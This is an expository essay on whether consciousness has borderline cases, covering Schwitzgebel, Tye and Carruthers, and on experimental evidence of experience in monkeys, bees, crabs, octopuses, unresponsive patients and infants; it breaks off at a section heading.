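Adult human brains provide better evidence of abrupt change. Carruthers, writing on The Brains Blog, says that a human brain either broadcasts information widely or does not, with nothing in between. Schwitzgebel accepts that such jumps may be typical, but notes that researchers sometimes measure intermediate patterns. A defender of the sharp line has to show that no intermediate case ever occurs, in any species, even for a thousandth of a second. Freezing would not meet that standard, because water takes a little time to turn into ice.

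### The smallest possible experience

Experience might instead begin with something tiny. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, because someone with a single penny definitely has some money but can buy hardly any more than someone with none. A sea anemone, for example, might have a barely felt urge to pull away from something harmful. In an earlier version of the argument, *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), Schwitzgebel borrowed an illustration from Charles Siewert in which your visual field shrinks to a grey dot, which then disappears. Nothing else need change much at that moment, so the lack of sudden changes in brains and behaviour is no evidence against this view.

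It is hard to find an animal that has only the dot. A lizard sees a good deal, so if it has any visual experience, we would expect it to have more than a dot. Ants and snails also have senses that are far from minimal. If we keep looking for something simple enough, we may end up with a thermostat, which registers only whether a room is too cold. David Chalmers followed similar reasoning to a panpsychist conclusion. Theories that require a creature to represent itself don't help either, because it is hard to think of an animal whose only thought about itself would be "I exist".

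This argument assumes that an animal's experience is about as rich as its senses, which may be false. On the standard view, a picture shown for 30 milliseconds and then covered by another image can affect what a person does later even though she never experiences it. A lizard might use nearly all of its vision in this way and experience only a speck of it. But then we would need to explain why it experiences that speck and not the rest, and nobody seems to have an explanation. The Luminous Penny View is therefore harder to refute than the abrupt transition, but it has little to recommend it except the conviction that there must be a sharp line somewhere.

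### Why there seems to be no middle

The conviction that experience is either present or absent is very strong. Suppose a snail is in between having experience and having none. If we try to imagine what this is like for the snail, we might think of a dim sensation of damp, but that is already an experience, and without it we have imagined nothing at all. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, quotes Chalmers's remark that either there is something it is like to be a mouse or there is not, and that we can't define the mouse's experience into or out of existence. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, uses the familiar comparison with a light that is either on or off.

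Two philosophers have developed this thought into arguments that don't depend on how hard anyone has tried to picture a snail's mind. Michael Antony's, as Schwitzgebel reports it, runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand a vague concept, one must be able to conceive of a series of cases in which some feature gradually changes, with clear cases at one end, clear non-cases at the other and borderline cases in the middle.
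2. There is no such feature for experience.
3. So anyone who understands the concept of experience has a concept that is not vague.

For baldness, the feature is the amount of hair. Antony denies that having a point of view could be the corresponding feature for experience, because anything with a point of view already has experience. Facts about the brain could not be that feature either, because people who disagree completely about how experience relates to the brain still share the concept of experience.

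Simon thinks this is too quick. Someone might hold that the concept of a conscious being includes complexity, which does vary by small steps. He argues instead that every borderline case has some description that shows competent speakers why it is borderline. For example, anyone who knows what "tall" means can see why a man of five foot ten is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall among ordinary European men. Simon argues that no physical description of a fish or a slug could show why it is a borderline case of experience, because we can conceive of a *zombie*, a being physically just like a conscious one but with no experience. However much we learned about a slug's nerves, we could still suppose without contradiction that the slug definitely feels nothing.

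He thinks descriptions that mention experience also fail to show that it can be partly present. A person may fall asleep gradually, or listen to quieter and quieter sounds until she isn't sure whether she heard the last one. Both descriptions are compatible with a sharp cut-off that she didn't notice. To call her "borderline conscious" is to assert that she is in between without showing why.

Philip Goff also finds borderline experience unacceptable, and accepts panpsychism instead. He holds that someone who attends to her own conscious state in the right way grasps its essence. If so, it seems unlikely that experience has a vague boundary that nobody had noticed.

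### An impossible demand

Schwitzgebel replies that we could not imagine what a borderline state is like even if such states existed. To imagine what a state is like is to imagine it as definitely like something, and a borderline state is not definitely like anything. He compares the attempt to looking at a crowd through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald. We would see no borderline bald people, even if there were plenty in the crowd.

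A review of Michael Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* gives a related explanation. Thomas Nagel observed that we imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it. That state can resemble a borderline experience only by being borderline too, so we would never clearly succeed in imagining one.

These replies deal well with the attempt to picture the snail's mind from the inside, but Simon asked for any description at all that would show why the snail is a borderline case. Schwitzgebel answers that our inability to give one shows only that we don't understand experience well enough. In 1500, people knew gold, planets and living things by example but knew little about borderline cases of each. They might well have thought a sharp line divided living things from lifeless ones. Antony allows that our concept of experience could change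 as the concept of life did, so he and Schwitzgebel may disagree less about the world than about the concept we have now.

Simon would answer that vagueness concerns how we ought to use our words, so competent speakers must be able to respond to it. But he admits that if Russellian monism is true, there may be borderline cases of experience that we lack the concepts to recognise. On this theory, physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter, and matter's unknown inner nature explains experience. Simon considers the theory very speculative, but once we allow that a missing concept could hide borderline cases, our failure to describe one now is not strong evidence that none exist.

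Another worry is that one bald man can be closer to the borderline than another, while no definite experience seems closer than any other to being no experience. Schwitzgebel replies that cars and bicycles seem equally clear examples of vehicles, yet a motor home with its wheels off is a borderline case.

Still, he can say very little about what borderline experience is. Suppose we had an established theory, and knew from it that a brain with a shared workspace of a certain size definitely has experience, and that a brain whose workspace is 1,000 units smaller definitely has none. He could then point to a brain whose workspace is 360 units short and study how it works. At present he can only point to clear cases on each side and argue that something must lie between them.

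### Tye's sharp ingredient

Tye once defended borderline cases of experience, but now tries to accommodate both sides. His example was a tone that fades into silence. He later came to think that the listener has an experience throughout, because at the end she is hearing silence. In *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Schwitzgebel describes a paradox in Tye's book. Experience must be vague if it depends on ordinary physical processes, but it can't be vague if we cannot conceive of a borderline case.

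Tye divides experience into two parts, a basic ingredient he calls consciousness* and representation. Consciousness* is either present or absent. Even quarks have it, but they have no experiences, because an experience must also represent something, as seeing a tomato represents something red. In a brain, consciousness* passes from the particles to states that represent things and are ready to guide action and thought. A rock has no such states, so it has no experience, as Closer To Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness* notes in a summary that Tye approved. Unlike the presence of consciousness*, whether a state represents something in the right way can be vague.

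The reviewer of *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* objects that Tye's theory seems to draw an arbitrary line, which is why he had rejected other physical theories. If it can be vague whether a state is ready to guide action, then some states will be borderline. The ingredient either passes to a borderline state or does not, and it seems arbitrary which.

In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Tye explained that the borderline cases concern *what* a creature experiences. For example, a pressure may be on the border of pain, but someone who feels it definitely feels something. For a case in which it is unsettled whether there is experience at all, Tye needs a creature for which it is unsettled whether any of its states represent in the right way. Schwitzgebel complains that Tye gives no example of such a creature, although the lack of examples had convinced Tye that something about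 experience must be sharp.

P. D. Magnus raised another problem in reply to the same post. He imagined particles from deep space that lack the ingredient replacing the electrons in his body one by one. Losing one or two electrons would surely not end his experience, but it isn't clear how many would. One could say that a single particle with the ingredient is enough, though Schwitzgebel finds that answer ad hoc. Tye's ingredient keeps something sharp, but that gain seems too small to justify positing it.

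### No fact to find

Carruthers agrees with Antony and Simon that experience cannot be partly present, and with Schwitzgebel that what it depends on varies in small steps across species. On The Brains Blog, he concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether other animals have experience. He accepts global workspace theory, and the systems he considers relevant include those for reporting, reflecting and thinking about one's own states. Other animals have simpler forms of some of these systems and lack others, and one species may resemble us in ways that another doesn't.

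According to Carruthers, each of us learns what experience is from her own case, by thinking of it as *this*. That way of thinking doesn't settle how similar an animal's broadcasting system must be to a human's for the animal to have experience, so we could choose a boundary but not discover one. David Papineau illustrates a similar view with people who have a word for whale oil and then start using a petroleum product that looks and works the same. There may be no answer to whether their word already applied to the new product.

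Chin thinks choosing a boundary could be a respectable part of science. Biologists use several definitions of a species for different purposes, and he proposes that scientists could settle what counts as conscious in a similar way, as long as the evidence constrains their choices. It still seems wrong to settle whether a snail is in pain by choosing a definition, but Carruthers would say that people who react this way are assuming there is some further property beyond the way the snail's nervous system works. He thinks there is no such property, so it does not matter that the question of whether the snail is in pain has no answer.

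In the comments on The Brains Blog, Eric Thomson objected that a cat may have experiences even if we can never know what they are like. Carruthers thinks the question "Does it have states like *this*?" would have no answer even if someone knew everything about the cat's mind, so his argument does not rely on our ignorance.

He also accepts a harder consequence of his view, which is that there is no fact about whether human infants and some adults with brain damage have experience, because they too have only part of the system. Most people are far surer that a newborn's stomach ache hurts than of any theory about broadcasting. If the theory leaves that unsettled, we have good reason to doubt that it has correctly identified what we mean by experience. Schwitzgebel's view avoids this problem, because he thinks dogs and newborns definitely have experience and only some simpler creatures are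 borderline.

### A garden snail

Suppose that a garden snail draws in its eye stalks when someone touches them. The views give different accounts of whether it feels anything:

| View | What it implies about the snail |
|---|---|
| Abrupt transition | It definitely has experience or definitely has none, and an almost identical animal could be on the other side of the line |
| Smallest possible experience | It definitely has experience or definitely has none, but it might have only a speck |
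| Borderline cases (Schwitzgebel) | It may be neither definitely true nor definitely false that it has experience |
| Sharp ingredient (Tye) | Its particles have the ingredient, but it may be vague whether any of its states represent in the way experience requires |
| No fact of the matter (Carruthers) | There is no fact about whether it has experience, and none about a dog either |

Even if experience has borderline cases, snails may not be among them. Schwitzgebel suggests that land snails and slugs might be in between if experience requires flexible learning, which bees show and sea hares, simple marine relatives of snails, apparently lack. If experience requires thoughts about one's own mental states, snails presumably have no experience, and the borderline cases might be clever birds and mammals. Tye thinks that honeybees have experience and box jellyfish do not, which leaves the question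 open for snails.

If biologists found that learning, memory and information sharing all improved sharply together between sea hares and land snails, an abrupt transition would look much more likely. Gradual differences count against an abrupt transition, but they are also what one would expect if experience began with a speck. No such study could detect Tye's ingredient, because he holds that physics describes only what particles are disposed to do, and that the ingredient belongs to their inner nature.

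Experiments on people could also help, since people can say what they noticed. Most people see a picture shown for 200 milliseconds before another image covers it, and don't see one shown for 30. At durations in between, they are often unsure. If their brain activity always fell into two distinct groups, that would favour a sharp line in humans. Intermediate activity would favour borderline cases, although a defender of the sharp line could still say that the viewer definitely either saw something or didn't, and could not tell which.

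Schwitzgebel and Carruthers disagree about whether the word "experience", which we learn from our own case, refers to a single property that extends to other species and fades out somewhere among them. They could agree about every nerve in the snail and everything it does, and still disagree about this. To settle the question, we would need to know what experience is in human beings, which we would not learn by studying more snails.

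## Evidence of experience without a report

Since people can say what they experience, researchers can check whether their behaviour ever responds to something they have not experienced. It does in *blindsight*, a condition that can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, the brain's main area for processing signals from the eyes. A patient says she is blind in part of her visual field, but if someone flashes a light there and makes her guess where it was, she does much better than chance. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, some patients can also tell an X from an O, grasp objects, or walk round obstacles that they say they can't see. Some are aware of nothing when they do this, while others sense that something is there but deny that they see it.

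*A little history goes a long way* describes how the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz separated guessing from seeing by giving patients what he called "commentary keys". After each guess, the patient pressed a key to indicate whether she had seen anything. Weiskrantz had also removed the primary visual cortex of a monkey named Helen. Nicholas Humphrey, then his student, recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) that she seemed completely blind until he began to offer her treats for reaching towards things. Seven years later she could run around a room full of obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor. Anyone watching would have said that she saw the peanuts, but she had no commentary keys to indicate whether she did.

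So a skilled response to something does not show that the creature experiences it. Blindsight does not show, however, that an animal could live its whole life without experience. People with blindsight are conscious of many other things, and they often need coaxing before they will guess at all.

### Monkeys that signalled a blank

In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig reported trying to give monkeys something like commentary keys. The monkeys had lost the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain, which would blind a person in the opposite half of the visual field. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson 2010) describes the two tasks Cowey and Stoerig used.

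In one task, a light flashed briefly in a corner of a screen, and the monkey got a reward for touching that spot. The monkeys were right more than 90 per cent of the time, even when the light was in the affected half. In the other task, some trials had no light, and on those the monkey got a reward for touching a white square. A monkey with an undamaged brain did this easily. The monkeys with brain damage reliably touched the white square both when there was no light and when a light flashed in the affected half.

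Touching the light merely results from detecting it. Touching the white square is closer to a report, because it depends on how the monkey classifies the trial. But the monkey touches whatever it expects to bring a reward, and isn't trying to tell anyone what it sees.

Kelly and Mole (2006), in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys*, objected that a monkey might see the light in one task and miss it in the other. The task with the white square has a more complicated rule, so the monkey has more to keep in mind. People with a lot to keep in mind tend to overlook things at the edge of their attention, and perhaps the monkeys did too. If so, they may have been fully conscious of the lights they touched in the simpler task.

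Allen-Hermanson accepts that the original experiments can't rule this out, but he doubts that damage to the visual cortex would impair memory or attention. He also finds it odd that the monkeys didn't touch the light in the second task, since they would have got a reward for doing so if they could find it without seeing it. Perhaps they needed coaxing, as human patients do. He proposes testing both responses to the same flash, as Weiskrantz did with people.

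Yoshida and Isa came closer to this in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (2015), which tested two monkeys with identical stimuli in both tasks. They measured sensitivity, which is how well an animal distinguishes a light from no light, or one position from another, regardless of how willing it is to signal a light. Both monkeys were more sensitive when choosing a position than when indicating whether there was a light, so caution alone does not explain their failures to signal one. But their sensitivity in the yes-or-no task was still above zero, as it is for a human patient known as G.Y., which makes it harder to say that the monkeys were aware of nothing.

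Yoshida and Isa also point out that a human "yes" is a report of awareness, while a monkey's "yes" is an economic decision. G.Y. was reluctant to say "yes" when asked what he saw, but not when he could guess. Nobody explained the difference between reporting and guessing to the monkeys. Their behaviour is good evidence that the damage left them with two ways of using visual information, as it does in people. It is weaker evidence that one of these ways involves experience, because that inference relies on what human patients say.

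Another method needs no trained report. If someone's right eye sees a face and her left eye sees a taco, she usually sees one, then the other, rather than a mixture. *A new no-report paradigm* describes an experiment that put a small moving spot in each picture and asked people to look at the spot. The experimenters could infer which picture a person was seeing from the spot she followed, and they were right 93 per cent of the time on average. They then used the method with two monkeys that had never learned to report what they saw. One advantage is that brain activity during the task can't be due to preparing a report, because a monkey's eye movements are a result of what it sees and not a report. The method assumes that a monkey has experiences and helps to find out which one it is having.

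### Choosing whether to take a test

The psychologist Robert Hampton looked for a sign that a monkey knows whether it remembers something (*Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, 2001). Two monkeys saw a picture, and the test was to pick it out from several others after a delay. On two-thirds of the trials, they could choose whether to take the test just before it appeared. On the rest, they had to take it. A correct answer earned a favourite food and a wrong one earned nothing, while declining the test guaranteed a less attractive food.

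The forced trials show how well the monkey does when it cannot decline. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture 60 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses among four pictures. On forced tests it will be right 60 per cent of the time from memory and another 10 per cent by luck, or 70 per cent in all. If it declines tests at random, it will still be right on 70 per cent of those it takes, but if it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will be right on all of them.

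Hampton's monkeys did better on the tests they chose than on the ones they were forced to take. They were also more likely to decline a test after a longer delay. When he showed them no picture at the start, they overwhelmingly declined. One monkey met all the criteria he had set for remembering that it remembered, and the other met all but one. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) later found that the behaviour carried over to several new kinds of test.

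An earlier experiment with a dolphin shows why the details matter. The dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. It could also press a third paddle to skip to an easier trial, which it mostly did when the tone was just below 2,100 hertz and hard to classify. But Hampton explains in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009) that the dolphin may simply have learned that tones in that range seldom led to a reward. Or it may have noticed its own hesitation, or pressed the third paddle because it wasn't strongly drawn to either of the others.

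The monkeys could not have relied on particular pictures, because these changed every day. They had to choose whether to take the test before it appeared, so they could not hesitate over the answers, and no answer competed with the decision to decline. Hampton tentatively concluded that the monkeys probably consulted something private. It remains possible that they could tell whether they were alert, perhaps from their posture. But to explain why they declined when there had been no picture, one would also have to assume that seeing a picture made them alert.

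Declining resembles saying "I've forgotten", but a monkey could decline without being able to say what it had remembered or forgotten. Hampton describes a possible "memory flag", an internal signal that is present whenever there is a memory but carries none of the memory's content. The monkey would decline if the flag was missing. This would be a simple form of metacognition, since the monkey would be responding to the state of its own memory rather than to anything outside. The monkey would not need to feel sure or unsure to do this.

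Hampton, Engelberg and Brady (2020), in *Explicit memory and cognition in monkeys*, say that they study what access to memory allows an animal to do, not what that access is like. They also report that capuchin monkeys, pigeons and dogs have done much worse than rhesus monkeys on tests of metacognition. These results don't show that dogs feel less than rhesus monkeys do, since a person who is very bad at judging her own memory can still be hurt by a toothache. Poor metacognition would count strongly against experience only if higher-order theories are right that a conscious state is one the creature has a thought about.

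### Cues too brief to see

Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, used a task in which people do opposite things depending on whether they see a cue. Thirty-six people looked for a reward in one of two treasure chests on a screen. A star appeared by one chest, and the reward was always in the other. When the star stayed long enough to see, people quickly learned to choose the opposite chest. When another image covered it after 17 or 33 milliseconds, they said they had seen no star, yet they chose the chest beside it more often than chance. The researchers summarised the task in *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*.

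Rhesus monkeys did the same. With the brief cues they were right only 43.5 per cent of the time over hundreds of trials. If they had not registered the brief star at all, they would have scored about 50 per cent, and a result that far below chance would occur by luck roughly twice in ten thousand attempts. They must therefore have registered the star and been drawn towards it, but they failed to learn the rule that they easily learned with longer cues.

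The researchers concluded that monkeys have both conscious and unconscious perception. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, objects that this is circular. The only evidence that the long cue is consciously perceived comes from people's reports, and the question was whether an animal that responds like a person also has the same experience. He suggests that a longer cue may be strong enough to enter working memory, where it can override the automatic tendency to look towards a flash. In people this comes with awareness, but perhaps it doesn't in monkeys.

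Calling the argument "circular" seems too strong, because the researchers did not assume that monkeys are conscious. They inferred a further similarity from a detailed one, as people usually do when they attribute experience to others, and monkeys' visual systems are much like ours. But Gutfreund is right that the experiment does not test that inference.

In a commentary on the study, Hampton (2021) asked why looking away from a star would require consciousness when people can learn rules of grammar without it. He argued that success at the task can't show that consciousness is present until a theory explains what consciousness contributes to the task. He also rejected the researchers' description of the result as a double dissociation, which would require two manipulations with opposite effects on two tasks. The researchers had varied only how long the cue lasted in a single task, so one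 process could produce both results if it responded differently to weak and strong signals.

Gutfreund makes a similar complaint about a 2020 experiment by Andreas Nieder and colleagues, in which crows indicated whether they had seen a very faint light. The crows had to wait before answering, and they could not prepare a movement in that time because a coloured signal after the delay determined whether "yes" meant moving or keeping still. Activity in part of the brain during the delay predicted their answer, so the crows held a judgement in mind and not just a plan to move. In Gutfreund's view, this shows that they decided whether a light was there, which they could have done without feeling anything.

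### Patients who do not respond

People with blindsight can respond to things they do not consciously see, whereas some brain injuries leave people with more experience than their behaviour shows. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who had been in a road accident five months earlier. Her doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state because she showed no sign of awareness. The researchers scanned her brain while asking her to imagine either playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. Activity rose in an area that helps to prepare movements when they mentioned tennis, and in areas that people use to find their way around when they mentioned the house. Healthy volunteers given the same instructions showed the same patterns.

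Some critics suggested the word "tennis" might have set off this activity automatically, just as a familiar name can affect a sleeping person's brain. Owen and his colleagues replied that the activity lasted for the full thirty seconds of each task and stopped when they told the patient to rest. An automatic response should fade much sooner. She seems to have understood the request, remembered it and decided to follow it, which is good evidence of thought. It is also good evidence of experience, because she had been an ordinary person five months earlier, and ordinary people who imagine something for half a minute on request are aware of doing so.

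The woman made no report, but a later patient did. In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and others described scans of 54 patients, five of whom could change their brain activity on request. They asked one of the five to imagine tennis for "yes" and the house for "no", and he correctly answered five of six questions about his family and his past. These answers were reports in the full sense, even though he could not move.

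In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues published a much larger study from six centres. Of 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, brain scans or electrode recordings showed that 60, or 25 per cent, were following them. Some of the 241 had already shown signs of awareness at the bedside, such as following things with their eyes, so the result does not mean that a quarter of patients in a vegetative state are conscious.

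The study also tested 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, and only 43 of them, or 38 per cent, passed the brain tests. If the tests missed the same proportion of the silent patients, then about 60 / 0.38, or 158, of the 241 would have been able to follow commands. That figure is only an illustration, since the silent patients had different injuries and may have found the tests easier or harder. A patient who fails such a test may still be aware, but too tired or confused to follow the instructions, or no longer able to understand speech.

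### Trading harm for reward

Researchers cannot ask a hermit crab to imagine playing tennis, so they look for *markers*, observable features that make it more likely that an animal has experience. One much-discussed marker is a trade-off, in which an animal puts up with something harmful if it has enough to gain.

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave crabs small electric shocks through holes drilled in their shells. The crabs were more likely to leave a shell of a less preferred kind. Even those that stayed approached a new shell sooner when they were later offered one, and spent less time inspecting it. Elwood and Barry Magee later found that crabs were less likely to leave their shells when the water smelled of a predator.

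In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues reported a similar trade-off in bumblebees. The bees could drink from unheated feeders or from feeders heated to 55 degrees, hot enough to harm them. The hot feeders always contained a strong sugar solution. When the unheated feeders were just as sweet, the bees mostly avoided the hot ones, but they used the hot ones more as the sugar in the unheated feeders got weaker. They chose by the colours they had learned to associate with each feeder, so they were weighing the heat against the sugar before they touched either.

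These results rule out a fixed reflex, because a reflex would make the animal withdraw regardless of what it stood to lose. The bees' use of colour also rules out the possibility that sugar on the tongue merely dulls the nerves that detect heat. But the results don't rule out an unconscious process that weighs harms against benefits. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, more readily crosses a repellent barrier to reach food when it is hungry. Perhaps these worms feel something, but few people who find the hermit crab evidence persuasive would want to say so. A bee's trade-off involves memory and a worm's may not, which is a reason to take the bee more seriously, but we don't know whether weighing remembered harms requires feeling them.

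### The criteria of the 2021 review

In 2021 a team at the London School of Economics led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed more than 300 scientific publications for the British government, which wanted to know whether its animal welfare law should cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The team used eight criteria, most of which concern pain. None is conclusive alone, as the last column shows.

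| Criterion | What it excludes | What could still produce it without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Receptors for harmful stimuli | An animal that cannot detect injury | A reflex, such as a leg that withdraws after the spinal cord is cut |
| Brain regions that integrate information | Separate local circuits that control the whole body | Regulation of balance or blood pressure |
| Connections between these receptors and regions | Injury signals that never leave the limb | Changes in heart rate when a surgeon cuts an anaesthetised patient |
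| Painkillers or anaesthetics change the response | A response unrelated to injury signals | A drug that blocks nerves or makes the animal sluggish |
| Trade-offs between harm and reward | A fixed reflex | A process that adds up signals of harm and benefit |
| Flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound | One general escape reaction | A local circuit: a frog with a severed spinal cord still wipes an irritant off its skin |
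| Learning to associate things with harm | Merely becoming more or less responsive | Conditioning, which people can undergo without noticing the connection |
| Valuing painkillers when injured | A response that stops at the injury | Learning to return wherever the injury signal became weaker |

The last criterion is probably the most persuasive. After Robyn Crook injected a little acid into one arm of each octopus, the octopuses avoided the chamber where it had happened, even if they had liked it before. Injured octopuses came to prefer a chamber where she had given them a local anaesthetic, but uninjured ones did not, so the drug was not attractive in itself. The injured octopuses also stripped the skin from the injection site with their beaks, and stopped if they got the anaesthetic. A single process that acts to reduce the injury signal and can learn about places could explain all this,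 and it is hard to say what pain has that such a process would lack.

The team judged the evidence of experience to be very strong if an animal clearly met at least seven criteria, and strong if it met five or six. It rated the evidence as very strong for octopuses and strong for true crabs. The British government then extended its law to both groups. A low score often means only that few people have studied an animal, and the team warned against treating it as evidence that the animal feels nothing.

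Eight weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong one if they are independent, since it would be a coincidence for a creature without pain to have so many features that go with pain. But these criteria are not very independent. An animal that learns to avoid a harmful place must have receptors and some connection to the part of its brain that learns, so meeting one criterion makes several others likely whether or not the animal feels anything.

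### Abilities that conscious perception helps

In "The Search for Invertebrate Consciousness" (2020), Birch proposed a different method for studying animals, one that doesn't require first settling which theory of consciousness is true. It begins with what conscious perception seems to make easier for people. One example is learning to expect a puff of air in the eye after a tone. People can learn this without noticing the connection if the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. If a short silence separates the two, people seem to learn much better when they are aware of the connection. Birch's other examples were quickly unlearning a rule when it is reversed, and using one sense to recognise something first perceived through another.

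His argument from such abilities is roughly as follows:

1. Conscious perception of a stimulus helps people to do a cluster of things with it that unconscious perception does not.
2. If an animal can do the same cluster of things, and loses all of them together under conditions that would make the stimulus unconscious for a person, then conscious perception best explains the cluster.
3. So finding an animal like this would be evidence that it perceives some things consciously.

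Bumblebees have some of the relevant abilities. Bees that have learned to distinguish cubes from balls by touch in the dark can tell them apart by sight when they can't touch them. To apply Birch's method, researchers would have to show bees a cue and cover it almost at once, as Ben-Haim and colleagues did with monkeys. If the bees still turned towards the cue, but could no longer link events separated in time, unlearn a rule or match what they saw with what they had felt, those abilities would have disappeared together. A single marker can't provide this kind of evidence, which would also rule out the possibility that the bees' abilities are unrelated.

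Another explanation is that a brief cue produces a weaker signal, which might be enough to turn a bee's head but too faint for anything more difficult, whether or not the bee experiences strong signals. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to find cues that were equally strong in other respects and still had these different effects. Blindsight suggests that this may be possible in people, but nobody has a way to do it in bees.

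It is also uncertain which abilities belong in the cluster. Hampton and colleagues describe an earlier proposal that only conscious memory can store relations between things, such as which of two events came first. Later experiments found that people could remember such relations without being aware of it. Experiments could undermine each of Birch's examples in the same way. His proposal can survive without one or two of them, which is an advantage of looking for clusters, but it needs some ability that conscious perception does help.

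### Animals and infants in recent studies

*Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) extended Hampton's work to six monkeys and two kinds of memory. One requires the monkey to keep a picture in mind during the delay, while the other only requires it to find the picture familiar when it comes back. The monkeys judged both kinds of memory accurately, whether during the delay or at the test, so it is less likely that they rely on some accidental feature of one task. Their accuracy about familiarity during the delay is puzzling, because a monkey that is not keeping a picture in mind should have little to consult.

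Also in 2025, Fei Peng and colleagues reported in *Science* that bumblebees seem to pick up a good mood from one another. A bee that had just met a nestmate that had been given sugar was quicker to approach a flower whose colour was halfway between a colour that meant sugar and one that didn't. People in a good mood also tend to expect the best from ambiguous things. The sugar itself can't explain the result, because the bee that met the nestmate had had none. But seeing an excited bee might make another bee more active in general, or make it need less evidence before landing, without making it feel anything.

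Infobae, reporting on a feature in *New Scientist*, describes bumblebees that repeatedly roll small balls for no apparent reward, and a cleaner fish that dropped a piece of shrimp in front of a mirror and watched its reflection fall. The ball-rolling looks like play, and if the bees do it because they enjoy it, they have experience. But they might instead have inherited a tendency to handle small objects, which would help them with flowers. The fish seems to have been finding out how mirrors work, which is clearer evidence of thought than of feeling.

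Humphrey would not accept any of this as evidence of feeling in bees or fish. In *Sentience* (2022) he argued that only mammals and birds have phenomenal experience, and that other animals may perceive everything much as people with blindsight perceive things in their blind field. Allen-Hermanson has also considered whether some animals are "naturally blindsighted". But blindsight is a poor model for a bee, because people with blindsight rarely start an action in response to something in their blind field, whereas bees routinely explore, choose and learn by sight. To make the comparison work, Humphrey has to say that a differently built brain could do all this without experience, which may be true but which human blindsight does not show.

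Infants raise fewer doubts of this kind, because their brains are immature versions of brains that we know produce experience. In 2025 a team at University College London that included Lorenzo Fabrizi used brain scans to compare three networks that adults use in pain with the same networks in newborns, many of them premature. The network for locating and measuring a pain resembled the adult one by about 36 weeks of gestation, and the network for finding it unpleasant did so by about 38. The network for judging what a pain means was still immature several weeks later. If each network does the same job in a baby, a very premature baby might register an injury without minding it much, while a full-term baby might mind it without understanding it.

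This would be a fairly exact account of a simpler kind of pain, but the babies were scanned at rest, without any painful stimulus, so the scans show only how areas of the brain are connected. Even a response in these networks would not be conclusive, since a 2016 study found normal activity in the brain's supposed pain network in two adults born unable to feel pain. Such networks may respond to anything sudden and important.

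In a 2025 study, Tristan Yates, Nicholas Turk-Browne and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 babies, aged between four months and two years, while they looked at photographs. When the hippocampus, which adults need to remember events, was more active as a baby saw a picture, the baby later tended to look longer at that picture than at a new one. The effect was clear only from about the age of one. Adults usually store memories this way when they are conscious of what they see, so the result fits the idea that one-year-olds have experiences and record them. We can infer little from it about younger babies, who might experience a face vividly and keep no record of it.

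*Consciousness science* (2025), by Axel Cleeremans, Liad Mudrik and Anil Seth, lists a test for consciousness that would work for infants, patients and animals among the things the field has yet to develop. Gutfreund thinks there will never be one, because researchers can observe only behaviour and brains. The same reasoning would have applied to Owen's patient before anyone had found a way for such patients to answer questions. Yet hardly anyone thinks the claim that she was aware was mere belief, because researchers already knew so much about what the same brain activity goes with in other people. They know much less about what it would go with in a crow, and almost nothing about a crab.

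## Deciding which systems have some thought or experience

A test for experience is hard to check, because checking it seems to require knowing already who has experience. A company that makes a pregnancy test can try it on women whose doctors already know from a scan whether they are pregnant. The trial gives the test's *sensitivity*, which is the share of pregnant women it detects, and its *specificity*, which is the share of the other women it correctly clears. Nobody has a scan that shows experience. Researchers can ask an adult whether she saw a flash, but an adult who can answer hardly needs the test. The problem runs like this:

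1. To know how reliable a test for experience is in some group, we need another way to tell which members of the group have experience.
2. We have another way only for people who can report, nearly all of them adults or older children.
3. So we know how reliable the test is only in the group that doesn't need it.

A test for consciousness that works well on adults may work badly on anything else. Bayne, Seth and colleagues, in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), give the example of following commands. A patient who squeezes a doctor's hand on request is almost certainly conscious, although people sometimes obey simple commands during certain epileptic seizures, when it is unclear whether they are fully unconscious. A computer program also follows commands, but few people would take that alone as a sign of experience.

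Researchers can extend a trusted test to slightly different cases. Owen's brain scans were convincing partly because imagining tennis on request is a way of following a command, and doctors already accepted visible command-following as a sign of awareness. But this approach doesn't help researchers judge whether a crab is aware.

We could use a theory of consciousness to decide what to look for in a crab, but the theory itself needs testing. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* illustrates the difficulty with fish. If experience requires loops of activity between the thalamus and the cortex, fish feel no pain, because they have no cortex. If local feedback within the brain is enough, they may feel pain. We could choose between these theories if we knew whether fish feel pain, but to know that, we would need to know which theory is right. Bayne and colleagues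 add that researchers take at least 22 theories seriously, and that many of them are about adult humans, so it is often unclear how to apply them to other creatures.

Some scientists replace the question of whether a system has experience with questions about things that are easier to measure. In 2017 Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues proposed asking whether information is available throughout a system and whether the system monitors itself. The answers don't tell us whether a crab's injury hurts unless someone also shows that these abilities amount to experience.

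### Experience as a natural kind

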